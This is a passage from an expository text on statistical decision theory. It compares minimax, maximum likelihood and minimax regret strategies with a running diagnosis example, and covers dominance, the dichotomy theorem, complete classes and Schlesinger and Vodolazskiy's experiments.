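Suppose again that θ can only be 0.05 or 0.95. The oracle risk is 0.040 at both values, and the minimax risk without a label is 0.159. One label lowers the minimax risk to 0.067. The rule with c = 1.13 has this risk at both values and is the Bayes strategy for equal weights on them, so it is minimax by the equal-risk test. With more labels the minimax risk approaches 0.040, because the regret of the maximum likelihood strategy goes to zero at both values and the minimax strategy's largest risk can be no higher than that of the maximum likelihood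 strategy. If Θ also includes 0.5, the minimax risk is 0.159 again, however many labels there are.

Savage states that data leave V unchanged exactly when some least favourable prior stays least favourable after every possible observation. He states this for regret, but the argument also works for risk. A least favourable prior with all its weight on one θ always meets this condition, because no data can change it. Equal weights on θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.95 fail it, because label 1 raises the weight on θ = 0.95 to 0.95, which the statistician can exploit.

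The loss can make the difference too. Savage discusses two problems from Hodges and Lehmann about a coin with an unknown probability p of heads, which someone has seen tossed n times. In the first, the person announces a number a between 0 and 1 as a forecast of the next toss, and pays (1 − a)² for heads or a² for tails. The expected payment is

(a − p)² + p(1 − p).

Announcing ½ gives a loss of ¼ whatever p is, and it is the best forecast when p = ½. The theorem therefore applies, and a minimax forecaster ignores every earlier toss. In the second problem, the person estimates p and the loss is only (a − p)². Someone who knew p would have zero loss, so data can help, and the minimax estimator uses the tosses.

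Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy overstate the theorem in one case. Two equally likely states produce signals with distributions p₁ and p₂, each known only to belong to the same set. Because the two distributions might be identical, no strategy can guarantee an error probability below ½. They conclude that minimax strategies cannot take advantage of a learning sample. But the theorem rules out only a lower worst-case risk, and some strategies that use the sample match random guessing in the worst case and have a lower error probability for other pairs of distributions.

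To see this, take one earlier signal from each state and any fixed set A of signals. If only the signal from state 1 fell in A, guess state 1 for new signals in A and state 2 for the rest. If only the signal from state 2 did, do the reverse. Otherwise toss a coin. With a and b for the probabilities of A under p₁ and p₂, the error probability is

½ − ½(a − b)².

This strategy's risk is never above ½, so it is also minimax. Savage, following Wald, insists on discarding a minimax strategy when another is never worse and sometimes better. This requirement rules out pure guessing here but does not help in the running example, where the sign of x is the only rule with a risk as low as 0.159 at θ = 0.5.

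### The case for minimax

The argument for choosing a minimax strategy has four premises.

1. No strategy is best at every θ, so the decision-maker needs some way to compare risk curves.
2. There is no trustworthy prior, so the decision-maker has no weights with which to average a curve.
3. The largest risk needs no prior, and it is a guarantee: whatever θ is, the expected loss is no higher.
4. When choosing without a prior, one should prefer the strategy with the lowest guarantee.

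The first is a fact about most problems, and the third follows from the definition of risk. Wald relied mainly on the second. In his 1950 book, he wrote that minimax seems "a reasonable solution" when a prior does not exist or is unknown (quoted in Manski, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*).

The fourth premise is the least secure. A low guarantee is worth having, but that does not justify ignoring the rest of the curve. Savage thought minimax could not be defended categorically and offered a conditional defence. If someone recommends another strategy because of long experience or a broker's tip, the user of minimax can answer that minimax can lose at most V, and that the other person cannot say the same of the alternative. This is a good answer if V is small and the alternative could lose a great deal at values of θ that are not absurd.

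Savage added that V is often small in practice because observations are cheap to collect. However, he used "loss" to mean regret. When the loss is ordinary risk, as it was for Wald, the theorem on ignored data shows that this argument fails in many problems. In the running example, the guarantee is 0.159 whether there are no labels or a million.

### The charge of pessimism

Preparing for the worst makes sense in a real game, where the opponent is trying to bring it about, but no opponent sets the value of an unknown parameter. For example, no one adjusts the share of ill patients in a clinic to make the doctor's decision rule perform badly.

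Defenders can reply that the definition of minimax doesn't require an opponent, and that the guarantee holds however θ came about. Savage called it a misunderstanding to think that minimax assumes a malevolent Nature, and he regarded Nature's weights as a mathematical device that helps with proofs. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* similarly treats Nature as a way of expressing the decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty. This answers the factual complaint, but the decision-maker still has to explain why the attitude should be so extreme.

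Savage's example shows how extreme the minimax rule can be. A person about to use a ladder realises it may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 through injury if it is defective. Buying limits the loss to 1 in either case and is the best choice if the ladder is defective, so the theorem applies. Suppose a free test passes a defective ladder only once in a million times. If the ladder is defective, relying on the test has an expected loss of 1.000009. This is more than the loss of 1 from buying, so the minimax choice is to throw the old ladder away whatever the test shows.

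Savage thought this absurd and proposed applying minimax to regret instead, which would let the ladder's owner benefit from testing. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, agrees that in some cases no experiment has any value to someone who applies minimax to ordinary losses. Manski shows that the same reasoning can lead a health planner to keep an old treatment however well a new one does in a trial.

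A related complaint is that a single improbable value of θ can determine the choice. Savage describes a manufacturer of paper napkins who must decide how much to spend on quality checks without knowing how the public will react to different levels of quality. If θ covers every possible public reaction, and the manufacturer cannot observe which is true, strict minimax would "remove him from the paper-napkin business", because the choice would depend on the worst conceivable reaction, however unlikely.

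In the running example, θ = 0.5 determines the minimax choice as fully as a remote value would, though it is not remote. The rule based on equal weights (c = 0.28) has lower risk than ignoring the label whenever θ is below about 0.32 or above 0.68. At worst its risk is only 0.009 higher, but that is enough to rule it out under minimax.

The usual reply is to leave implausible values out of Θ. Manski's account of Wald's procedure starts with a list of the states the decision-maker considers possible, which need not include absurd ones. Wald also remarked that applied problems often allow such a restriction, though he was concerned with the conditions of his theorems. Savage imagined an investigator who takes account of every opinion colleagues would consider reasonable and excludes those they would find absurd.

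Narrowing the range of θ can lower the minimax rule's risk considerably. Suppose the doctor is sure that at least 80 percent of the clinic's patients are ill, so that θ lies between 0.8 and 0.95. The minimax threshold is then −0.69 instead of 0. The rule's largest risk is 0.112, at θ = 0.8. At θ = 0.95 its risk is 0.062, compared with 0.159 for the threshold of 0 and 0.040 for an oracle.

The improvement depends on the doctor being right about the range. If θ is really 0.05, the same rule is wrong 36 percent of the time. Setting a sharp limit also requires a strong assumption about θ, since the doctor has to guard fully against 0.80 and not at all against 0.79. More labels would not correct a mistaken range, because the narrower Θ has its own saddle point, at 0.8, and a doctor who follows minimax ignores the labels there too.

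## When one strategy is better at every parameter value

The minimax and maximum likelihood strategies each have the lower risk at some values of θ, so people with different views about θ can reasonably disagree about which to use. They have much less reason to disagree when one strategy has lower risk than another at every value of θ. In the running example, the maximum likelihood strategy has higher risk at every value of θ than a rule that uses the same label and signal.

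A strategy δ′ *strictly dominates* δ if R(δ′, θ) < R(δ, θ) for every θ in Θ. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy call a strictly dominated strategy *improper*. A strategy δ′ *weakly dominates* δ if R(δ′, θ) ≤ R(δ, θ) for every θ, with strict inequality for at least one. A strategy is *admissible* if nothing weakly dominates it. Every improper strategy is inadmissible, but some inadmissible strategies are not improper, because a tie at a single θ prevents strict dominance.

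A very bad strategy can avoid being improper if it ties with better strategies at a single parameter value. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, consider a policymaker who wants an outcome to equal 1 and sets an instrument to a. Each unit of the instrument changes the outcome by an unknown amount θ, so the loss is (1 − aθ)². The policymaker has a normal estimate X of θ. The plug-in action is 1/X, which is enormous when X is near zero, and its risk is infinite at every θ except 0. Doing nothing has a loss of 1 at every θ, but it only weakly dominates the plug-in rule, because at θ = 0 the instrument has no effect and every action has a loss of 1. For the same reason, no strategy in this problem is improper.

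Such ties are unusual when the payoffs are arbitrary numbers. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) proves that, for all but exceptional payoffs, an action that is weakly dominated by a mixture of other actions is also strictly dominated by some mixture. But the risks in a statistical problem are not arbitrary, and a policy could plausibly have no effect.

### A better rule than maximum likelihood

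The maximum likelihood strategy is the rule with trust c = 1.47. To see whether another c would be better, take the slope of the risk q·Φ(−1 − c) + (1 − q)·Φ(c − 1) as c increases, where q is again the probability that the label matches the current state:

(1 − q)·φ(c − 1) − q·φ(c + 1).

Since φ(c − 1) divided by φ(c + 1) is e²ᶜ, the slope is positive exactly when e²ᶜ > q/(1 − q). The risk therefore falls until c reaches

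½·ln(q/(1 − q))

and rises from there on. This is the best c for someone who knows θ but has to use a rule from this family.

The best c is largest when q is largest. Within Θ, q is at most 0.905, which it reaches at θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.95, so the best c is at most 1.13. Raising c from 1.13 to 1.47 increases the risk at every θ.

| θ | Risk, c = 1.13 | Risk, maximum likelihood (c = 1.47) |
|---|---|---|
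| 0.50 | 0.284 | 0.344 |
| 0.75 | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| 0.90 | 0.113 | 0.128 |
| 0.95 | 0.067 | 0.071 |

The maximum likelihood strategy gives the label too much weight because its two estimates are inconsistent. After label 1 the decision-maker acts as if θ were 0.95, and after label 2 as if it were 0.05. Either way, the decision-maker assumes the label has a 95 percent chance of matching the current state, but no single θ in the range makes that chance higher than 90.5 percent.

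### The dichotomy theorem

This calculation compares rules from only one small family. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy adapt a theorem from multi-criteria optimisation to cover all strategies. They prove that if Θ is finite, every strategy is either improper or a Bayes strategy for some fixed weights on Θ, but not both.

When θ has only two possible values, a graph can show the theorem. Each strategy is a point, with its risk at the first value on the horizontal axis and its risk at the second on the vertical axis. Because a decision-maker can randomize between strategies, the points fill a convex region. A strategy is improper if the region contains another point both lower and further to the left. If there is no such point, a straight line can pass through the strategy's point with the rest of the region on or above it. The slope of the line gives the weights for which the strategy is Bayes.

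The general proof uses the minimax theorem from the previous section, but with a different payment. Take any strategy δ⁰ and define

F(τ, δ) = Σ τ(θ) · [R(δ, θ) − R(δ⁰, θ)],

where the sum runs over Θ. This is the weighted average of how much worse δ is than δ⁰. Nature chooses the weights τ to make it large, and the statistician chooses δ to make it small. F is linear in the weights when δ is fixed, and linear in the decision probabilities when τ is fixed. The set of weights and the set of strategies are both closed, bounded and convex. The order of the two choices therefore makes no difference, and the game has a single value V. It cannot be positive, because the statistician can always choose δ⁰ itself and make F zero. Two cases remain.

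- **V < 0.** The statistician has a strategy δ* for which F(τ, δ*) ≤ V whatever the weights are, including weights entirely on one θ. So R(δ*, θ) − R(δ⁰, θ) ≤ V < 0 at every θ, and δ* strictly dominates δ⁰.
- **V = 0.** Nature has weights τ* for which F(τ*, δ) ≥ 0 whatever δ is. No strategy then has a lower average risk than δ⁰ under τ*, so δ⁰ is a Bayes strategy for τ*.

A strategy cannot be both Bayes and improper, because a strategy that strictly dominates it would have a lower average risk under any weights.

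In game theory, the same result says that a strategy in a finite two-player game is strictly dominated by some mixture exactly when it is never a best response to anything the opponent might do, including randomizing. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) credits results of this kind to David Pearce's 1984 work. In a decision problem the opponent is Nature, and a best response to Nature's weights is a Bayes strategy.

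The proof also shows that δ* maximizes the smallest improvement on δ⁰ over all θ, and that it is a Bayes strategy for τ*. When δ⁰ is the maximum likelihood strategy in the running example, δ* is the rule with c = 1.13, and τ* puts half its weight on θ = 0.05 and half on θ = 0.95. The smallest improvement is 0.0034, at these two values. No strategy can improve on maximum likelihood by more than that at every θ, because none has a lower average risk over the two values than δ*.

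In the running example, Θ is a closed interval rather than a finite set, and the risk of every strategy is continuous in θ. The proof still works under these conditions, using a version of the minimax theorem for infinitely many parameter values.

### Complete classes

The dichotomy is close to an older result of Wald's. A set of strategies is a *complete class* if every strategy outside it is weakly dominated by one inside, so a decision-maker can ignore the strategies outside it without losing anything. In several of Wald's theorems, the Bayes strategies form a complete class, so every admissible strategy is Bayes. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser explain in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) that these theorems rest on strong assumptions of compactness and continuity.

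For finite Θ, completeness follows from the dichotomy, because a strategy that is not Bayes is improper and the δ* that dominates it is Bayes. The dichotomy also implies that no Bayes strategy is improper, though a Bayes strategy may still be inadmissible.

For example, suppose θ can be as high as 1. A doctor guesses state 1 after label 1, but reads the test backwards after label 2, guessing state 1 when x is negative and state 2 when x is positive. If θ = 1, label 2 never occurs and the doctor is never wrong. The doctor's strategy is therefore a Bayes strategy when all the weight is on θ = 1, and no strategy strictly dominates it. Reading the test correctly after label 2 is just as good at θ = 1 and better at every other θ, so it weakly dominates the doctor's strategy.

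This can happen only because the weights are zero at most values of θ. If Θ is finite and every θ has positive weight, a Bayes strategy is always admissible. A strategy that was never worse and was better at some θ would have a lower average risk, but a Bayes strategy has the lowest average risk by definition. A Bayes strategy is also admissible if it is the only Bayes strategy for its weights.

The converse can fail, because some admissible strategies are Bayes only for weights that are zero at some θ. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, studied which strategies are admissible when there are finitely many distributions and decisions. Duanmu and colleagues need no such conditions. They show that, roughly, a strategy is admissible exactly when it is Bayes for weights that are positive at every θ, where some weights may be infinitesimal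 (greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number).

The set of possible parameter values is not always compact. For example, the set of all possible means of a normal distribution is unbounded. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that Bayes strategies generally do not form a complete class in such problems. Wald therefore introduced a larger class, "Bayes in the wide sense". A strategy belongs to this class if, for suitably chosen priors, its average risk comes as close as one likes to the smallest possible.

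### Why maximum likelihood is usually not a Bayes strategy

A Bayes strategy uses the same weights τ(θ) for every z, so the learning data affect it only through the likelihood p(z; θ), which changes how much each θ counts. The maximum likelihood strategy uses only one value of θ, the estimate θ̂(z). To write it in the Bayes form, one would usually have to choose new weights after seeing the data.

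In the running example, after seeing the label, a Bayes decision-maker assigns state 1 a probability equal to a weighted average of the possible values of θ. To reproduce the maximum likelihood strategy, this average must be 0.95 after label 1. Since no θ is above 0.95, all the weight must be on θ = 0.95. After label 2 the average must be 0.05, which requires all the weight to be on θ = 0.05, so no fixed weights meet both requirements.

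The maximum likelihood strategy is improper in the running example for any number of labels, because a sample of all 1s still gives the estimate 0.95 and a sample of all 2s still gives 0.05.

Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy make the same criticism of the joint rule, which maximises over the state and the parameter together. This rule is equivalent to choosing weights on Θ separately for each observed signal, whereas a Bayes strategy uses the same weights for every signal. They illustrate this with a problem with two possible parameter values, or models, and no learning data.

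An object is equally likely to be in state A or state B, and its signal is a point in the plane whose coordinates are independent and normal with variance 1. In state A, the mean is (0, 0) under both models. In state B, it is (0, 1) under the first model and (1, 0) under the second. Under the joint rule, the decision-maker guesses B if either version of B fits the signal better than A, which happens when at least one coordinate exceeds 0.5. The boundary between the two guesses therefore consists of two half-lines that meet at a right angle.

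A Bayes strategy with weights τ₁ and τ₂ on the two models leads to the guess B when

τ₁·exp(x₂ − ½) + τ₂·exp(x₁ − ½) > 1.

The boundary is a smooth curve if both weights are positive and a single straight line if one is zero. No choice of weights gives the joint rule's right-angled boundary, so the joint rule is improper. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy report that its error probability is about 0.37 under either model, compared with about 0.35 for the Bayes strategy with equal weights.

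The joint rule does worse because state B has two chances to fit the signal and state A has only one. When the object is in state A, the probability that both coordinates are below 0.5 is 0.69², or 0.48, so the guess is wrong more than half the time. The guess is wrong only 21 percent of the time when the object is in state B. The Bayes strategy removes most of this imbalance by averaging the two versions of B instead of taking the one that fits better.

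The same rule results from unsupervised learning with a sample of one, in which the decision-maker uses the signal first to estimate the model and then to classify the object as if the estimate were true.

However, the joint rule is not always improper. In the running example, it has c = 0.64 and is the Bayes strategy for weights of one half each on θ = 0.124 and θ = 0.876.

### Exceptions

In one of their two papers, Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy claim that the maximum likelihood strategy can "almost never" be represented with constant weights. In the other, they claim more cautiously that the strategy is improper "for some complex objects". The cautious claim is easier to defend, because whether maximum likelihood is a Bayes strategy depends on what the decision is, how finely the signal varies and which values Θ includes.

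If the decision is to name θ itself, with a loss of 1 for any wrong value, maximum likelihood is a Bayes strategy for equal weights on a finite Θ, because always naming the value with the largest p(z; θ) maximizes the average chance of being right under these weights. Since every weight is positive, the strategy is also admissible. It may be inadmissible when the estimate is used for a decision with a different loss, but not always. *An analytic example of latent information prior* (2014) lists all the admissible nonrandomized decisions, including maximum likelihood, in a small problem where the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

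A coarse signal can also make maximum likelihood a Bayes strategy. Suppose the blood test in the running example shows only whether x is positive or negative. The result matches the patient's true state with probability 0.841. After label 1 and a negative result, someone who acts as if θ = 0.95 puts the odds in favour of state 1 at

19 × 0.159/0.841 ≈ 3.6

and guesses state 1. With half the weight on 0.05 and half on 0.95, the odds are only about 1.8, but the guess is the same. The two strategies agree in every case, so maximum likelihood is now a Bayes strategy and nothing strictly dominates it. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy assume a finite set of signals in their proof, so this kind of agreement can occur within their own theory.

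If Θ includes 0 and 1, the one-label maximum likelihood strategy is to repeat the label. Its risk, 2θ(1 − θ), is zero at θ = 0 and θ = 1. No strategy can have a risk below zero, so none strictly dominates this one.

No strategy weakly dominates maximum likelihood either. A strategy that did would need zero risk at both θ = 0 and θ = 1. For zero risk at θ = 1, it must guess state 1 after label 1, whatever the signal, and for zero risk at θ = 0, it must guess state 2 after label 2. Only the rule of repeating the label does both. Maximum likelihood is therefore admissible, and it is the Bayes strategy for a prior with half its weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1.

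The same is true with any number of labels, though the proof takes two steps.

1. If all the labels agree, the estimate is 0 or 1 and the maximum likelihood strategy is to repeat them. Its risk is still zero at θ = 0 and θ = 1. A strategy that weakly dominated it would need zero risk there too, so it would have to give the same guesses after unanimous labels.
2. That leaves the mixed samples, in which k of the n labels are 1 and k is neither 0 nor n. Take weights proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)] for θ strictly between 0 and 1. After these labels, the average of θ is exactly k/n, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate. The maximum likelihood strategy is therefore the unique Bayes strategy for these weights on the mixed samples. Any other strategy has a higher weighted risk there, so it must be worse at some θ.

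(The weights in step 2 have an infinite total, but the weighted risk from the mixed samples is finite.) Brown (1981), in *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces*, uses a similar stepwise construction, with a Bayes problem to solve at each stage. Snijders (1977), in *Complete Class Theorems for the Simplest Empirical Bayes Decision Problems*, found an essentially complete class for classification into two known distributions when there are finitely many possible outcomes. (In an essentially complete class, some member is at least as good as any given strategy outside it.)

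Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy introduce the one-label problem right after arguing that maximum likelihood can be improper, and say that the problem shows the method's main defect "more sharply". The maximum likelihood strategy's poor performance near θ = 0.5 is a serious defect, but the strategy is admissible in this problem, so no other strategy dominates it.

The one-label maximum likelihood strategy is improper again if the range of θ excludes 0 and 1, however little else it excludes. For example, if θ lies between 0.001 and 0.999, the strategy has c = 3.45, but the best c is never more than 3.11. At the ends of this range, the improvement is only about five fewer errors per million decisions.

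In problems like the running example, maximum likelihood is improper if, at every θ, some possible samples point to the highest value of θ and others to the lowest, and if the signal is fine enough that any weight on less extreme values would change some decision.

### Minimax and dominance

If Θ is finite, no minimax strategy is improper. Suppose δ¹ strictly dominates δ⁰, and let θ′ be the value at which the risk of δ¹ is largest. Then

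max R(δ¹, θ) = R(δ¹, θ′) < R(δ⁰, θ′) ≤ max R(δ⁰, θ).

The largest risk of δ¹ is lower than that of δ⁰, so δ⁰ is not minimax.

The proof requires that a worst value θ′ exists. If Θ is infinite, the risk of δ¹ may rise towards a limit without reaching it. The two strategies can then have the same worst-case limit even though δ¹ is better at every θ, as in Charles Stein's result on estimating three or more normal means.

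A strategy may weakly dominate a minimax strategy even when none strictly dominates it. In the policy problem with a single outcome and a single instrument, doing nothing is minimax, since every rule has a loss of 1 at θ = 0. Montiel Olea and colleagues compare doing nothing with a cautious rule that sets the instrument to X/(X² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the estimate. This value is close to 1/X when X is large compared with σ, but shrinks towards zero when X is small. The cautious rule's risk is 1 at θ = 0 and lower elsewhere, so it is also minimax and weakly dominates doing nothing.

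In the running example the minimax strategy is admissible, because no other strategy matches its risk at θ = 0.5.

### What dominance is worth

Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy regard impropriety as a serious defect in any application. It is certainly a reason to switch if a better strategy requires nothing extra. In the running example, the doctor can replace 1.47 with 1.13 and keep the same label and test. This prevents about six errors per hundred decisions at θ = 0.5, but only about one per three hundred at θ = 0.95.

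In other problems the better strategy may be hard to find. The theorem guarantees that one exists, but the proof describes δ* as the solution to a minimax problem over all strategies, which still has to be solved. The improvement may also be small. With ten labels in the running example, the regret of maximum likelihood at θ = 0.95 is about 0.003, so no strategy can improve on the risk of maximum likelihood by more than that at every θ.

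A strategy can vary with the data and still be dominated. *Counting Defiers* (2024) uses a maximum likelihood decision rule to analyse experiments, and defends the rule partly on the ground that it varies systematically with the data. In the running example, the maximum likelihood strategy also varies systematically with the data but is improper, while the minimax strategy is admissible even though it does not vary in this way.

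Admissibility does not guarantee that a strategy is good either. Suppose the doctor always assumes that θ = 0.95 and ignores the label. No other strategy has a risk as low at θ = 0.95, so this one is admissible. But if θ is 0.05, the doctor is wrong 65 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The maximum likelihood strategy is improper, yet its risk at θ = 0.05 is only 0.071.

If a strategy is improper, at least one other strategy is better at every θ, but a given Bayes strategy is not necessarily better than it. Choosing among the undominated strategies still requires another criterion. In the running example, dominance is a reason to replace maximum likelihood with the rule that has c = 1.13, but not with the minimax rule, whose risk at θ = 0.95 is more than twice that of maximum likelihood.

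## Measuring a strategy against the best achievable risk: minimax regret

Dominance rules out the maximum likelihood strategy in the running example, but it leaves every rule with c between 0 and 1.13. The minimax strategy is at the bottom of that range, and at θ = 0.95 its risk is nearly four times an oracle's. Someone who minds this gap can apply the worst-case idea to regret instead of risk. The *minimax regret strategy* is the one whose largest regret is smallest. It minimises

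max [R(δ, θ) − r(θ)], with the maximum over all θ in Θ,

where r(θ) is the oracle risk at θ. A high risk now counts against a strategy only where a lower one was possible.

Savage favoured this version of minimax, and his ladder example shows why. Suppose the free test always passes a sound ladder. An owner who relies on the test has no regret if the ladder is sound and an expected regret of 0.000009 if it is defective. An owner who throws away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, because he spends 1 on a new ladder and loses the gain of 1 from the old one. The minimax regret choice is therefore to trust the test.

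Economists use the criterion to choose between treatments after a trial. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, trace that literature to Wald, Savage and Manski. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy, who came to the criterion from pattern recognition, called the solution the "closest to optimal" strategy in a paper first posted in 2015. They said it generalises a 2007 method for problems where only the probabilities of the states are unknown. A second paper, from 2017, uses the name "minimax deviation"; its journal version appeared in 2022.

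Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy propose minimax regret to fill what they describe as a gap between maximum likelihood and minimax. They wanted a single method for any amount of data, including none.

### The rule for one label

The equal-risk test from the section on minimax also works for regret. Subtracting r(θ) lowers every strategy's risk at θ by the same amount, so a Bayes strategy for some weights also has the lowest average regret under those weights. If its regret reaches its maximum at every θ with positive weight, it is a minimax regret strategy.

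Without a label, the test again selects the rule that decides by the sign of x. This rule is a Bayes strategy for the prior that puts half its weight on θ = 0.05 and half on θ = 0.95, and its regret reaches its maximum of 0.118 at exactly those two values.

With one label, a larger c raises the regret at θ = 0.5 and, up to c = 1.13, lowers it at θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.95. The regrets at the three values are equal when c is about 0.60, and each is then 0.042. To check that no other strategy does better, put a third of the weight on each of the three values. After label 1, the average of θ² is 0.385 and the average of θ(1 − θ) is 0.115, so the Bayes strategy has

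c = ½·ln(0.385/0.115) ≈ 0.60.

Everywhere else in Θ the regret of this rule is below 0.042, so it passes the test.

| θ | Regret, minimax (c = 0) | Regret, maximum likelihood (c = 1.47) | Regret, minimax regret (c = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.042 |
| 0.75 | 0.032 | 0.133 | 0.037 |
| 0.90 | 0.089 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 0.95 | 0.118 | 0.030 | 0.042 |

The new rule has lower risk than minimax when θ is below about 0.23 or above 0.77, and lower risk than maximum likelihood when θ is between about 0.07 and 0.93, so it dominates neither. A doctor who uses it makes about four more errors per hundred patients than one who ignores the label when θ = 0.5, and nearly eight fewer when θ = 0.95.

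With a second label, the minimax regret strategy shifts the threshold by about 0.73 if the two labels agree and leaves it at 0 if they differ. This lowers its largest regret further, to 0.029, compared with 0.093 for maximum likelihood. The minimax strategy's largest regret remains 0.118.

### Why the largest regret vanishes

Let δₙ be the minimax regret strategy for n learning observations and δₙᴹᴸ the maximum likelihood strategy for the same observations. By definition, no strategy has a smaller largest regret than δₙ. Together with the bound proved earlier for maximum likelihood, this gives

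max regret(δₙ, θ) ≤ max regret(δₙᴹᴸ, θ) ≤ B · max eₙ(θ),

where B is the largest possible loss minus the smallest and eₙ(θ) is the probability of a wrong estimate. For a finite Θ, under the conditions of that earlier proof, the right-hand side goes to zero. So the largest regret of the minimax regret strategy goes to zero too, and at least as fast as that of maximum likelihood.

The first inequality holds with any other strategy in place of maximum likelihood, and Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy conclude that their strategy is the best of all consistent strategies. This is true if strategies are ranked by their largest regret, but another consistent strategy may do better at a particular θ, as maximum likelihood does at θ = 0.95 in the table.

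If Θ is finite, a minimax regret strategy is also never improper. The argument is the same as for minimax, with regret in place of risk. The strategy is therefore a Bayes strategy for some weights, by the dichotomy theorem.

### Finding the weights

The weights come from a game like Wald's in which the statistician pays Nature the regret instead of the risk. If Nature has committed to weights τ(θ), the statistician's best reply is the Bayes strategy for them, and the average payment is

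G(τ) = min Σ τ(θ)·R(δ, θ) − Σ τ(θ)·r(θ), with the minimum over all strategies δ.

The first term is the lowest average risk for someone who knows only the weights and the data, and the second is the average risk for someone who also knows θ. G(τ) is therefore the average reduction in risk from knowing θ, and Nature chooses the weights τ* that maximize it. Since the average regret is linear in the weights and in the decision probabilities, the minimax theorem applies. The largest value of G equals the smallest possible worst-case regret, and the minimax regret strategy is a Bayes strategy for τ*.

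In the running example, G is 0 when all the weight is on θ = 0.5, because deciding by the sign of x is already the oracle's rule there. G is 0.027 with half the weight on 0.05 and half on 0.95, since one label is good evidence about which of the two values is true. G reaches its maximum of 0.042 with a third of the weight on each of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95.

Finding the maximum is easier because G is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. G is concave because the average regret of any fixed strategy is a linear function of the weights, and G is the minimum of these functions at each choice of weights. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy maximize G as follows, starting for instance from equal weights.

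1. Find the Bayes strategy for the current weights.
2. Calculate its regret Δ(θ) at every θ.
3. Let S be the smallest value of max Δ(θ) in any round so far, and s the largest value of Σ τ(θ)·Δ(θ).
4. Stop if S − s is less than the required accuracy ε.
5. Otherwise add γ·Δ(θ) to each weight, replace the result by the nearest set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and go back to step 1. The step size γ shrinks towards zero from round to round, but slowly enough that the sum of all the steps is infinite.

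The regrets Δ(θ) form a *supergradient* of G, meaning the slope of a plane that touches G at the current weights and never falls below it. Step 5 therefore moves weight towards the values of θ where the current strategy has the most regret.

The two bounds show how close the search is to the smallest possible largest regret. This minimum is at most S, the largest regret of a strategy already found. It is at least s, the average regret of the Bayes strategy for a given set of weights, because no strategy has a lower average regret under those weights, and a strategy's largest regret is at least its average.

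Suppose the search in the running example starts with equal weights on θ = 0.05, 0.10, ..., 0.95. The first Bayes strategy has c = 0.31. Its largest regret is 0.069 and its average regret is 0.030, so the minimax regret is between 0.030 and 0.069. The regret is 0.069 at the ends of the range and 0.011 at θ = 0.5, so the next round starts with more weight at the ends.

The published procedure for finding the nearest weights subtracts the excess equally from all the weights, sets any negative ones to zero and repeats until none is negative. If any of the correct weights are exactly zero, as most are here, the loop gets ever closer to the answer without stopping, so a program needs a stopping tolerance.

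### Experiments with one, two and four observations

Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy tested the method on four small classification problems. They published the results as risk curves, with comparisons for learning samples of size 1, 2 and 4.

The first problem is the running example with θ ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They call the risk of maximum likelihood strikingly high at some values. An exact calculation for one label confirms this. Maximum likelihood has a largest regret of 0.341, at θ = 0.5, while the minimax regret rule has c ≈ 0.66 and a largest regret of 0.049.

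In the second problem, Robbins's original one, the decision-maker sees earlier signals but not the states that produced them. Maximum likelihood then requires an iterative calculation, so Robbins had proposed a simpler estimate. Because the expected signal is 2θ − 1, his shortcut estimates θ by adding 1 to the average signal and halving the result. Minimax regret did best in this experiment, Robbins's shortcut came second and maximum likelihood did worst.

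The other two problems have equally likely states and a single normal signal with mean 0 in state 1 and mean θ in state 2, where θ is one of 61 values from −6 to 6. When the learning signals all came from state 2, minimax regret had no visible advantage over maximum likelihood. When they came from unknown states, minimax regret had lower risk than both maximum likelihood and a simpler estimate based on the average signal. This advantage was greatest for the smallest samples and was no longer significant with more than 10 observations.

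They also considered this last problem without learning data. They say that minimax then leads to an error probability of one half at every θ, whereas minimax regret gives a reasonable rule. That rule is to guess state 2 when |x| is greater than about 1.32. It is wrong about 9 percent of the time at θ = 6.

However, this comparison is unfair to minimax, because the rule with the cutoff of 1.32 is also a minimax strategy. At θ = 0 the two states produce identical signals, so every strategy has a risk of one half there, and this rule's risk is never higher than that.

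These experiments support the method for very small samples in problems with one unknown number. They provide little evidence about larger problems, where Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy expect serious computational difficulties. The accuracy was also fairly coarse. With ε set to 0.01, a computed strategy could have a largest regret up to 0.01 above the minimum, which is about a fifth of the minimum itself in the first problem.

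### Signals of unknown quality

The proof that the largest regret vanishes requires Θ to be finite. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) study a problem with a continuous parameter in which the largest regret does not vanish. There are two equally likely states, and the decision-maker sees n signals, each of which points to the true state with probability π. The unknown parameter is π, the quality of the signals, which can be anything from ½ (pure noise) to 1 (always right).

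The decision-maker has to assign a probability to each state. Regret is the expected squared difference between that probability and the one an oracle who knows π would assign.

After one signal, the oracle assigns probability π to the state the signal points to. If the decision-maker assigns it probability a, the regret is (π − a)². This is largest at one end of the range, π = ½ or π = 1, so the midpoint, a = ¾, minimizes the largest regret, which is then 1/16. Maximum likelihood cannot estimate π from a single signal, because both signals are equally probable whatever π is. Minimax applied to the loss itself would lead the decision-maker to ignore the signals, because the worst case is pure noise.

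Nature's least favourable weights change as the number of signals, n, grows. With one signal, they are one half on pure noise and one half on a perfect signal. With two, the weight on noise rises to about 0.59. With three or more, at least in the cases Che and colleagues solved, an imperfect signal replaces the perfect one, and its quality falls towards ½ as n increases.

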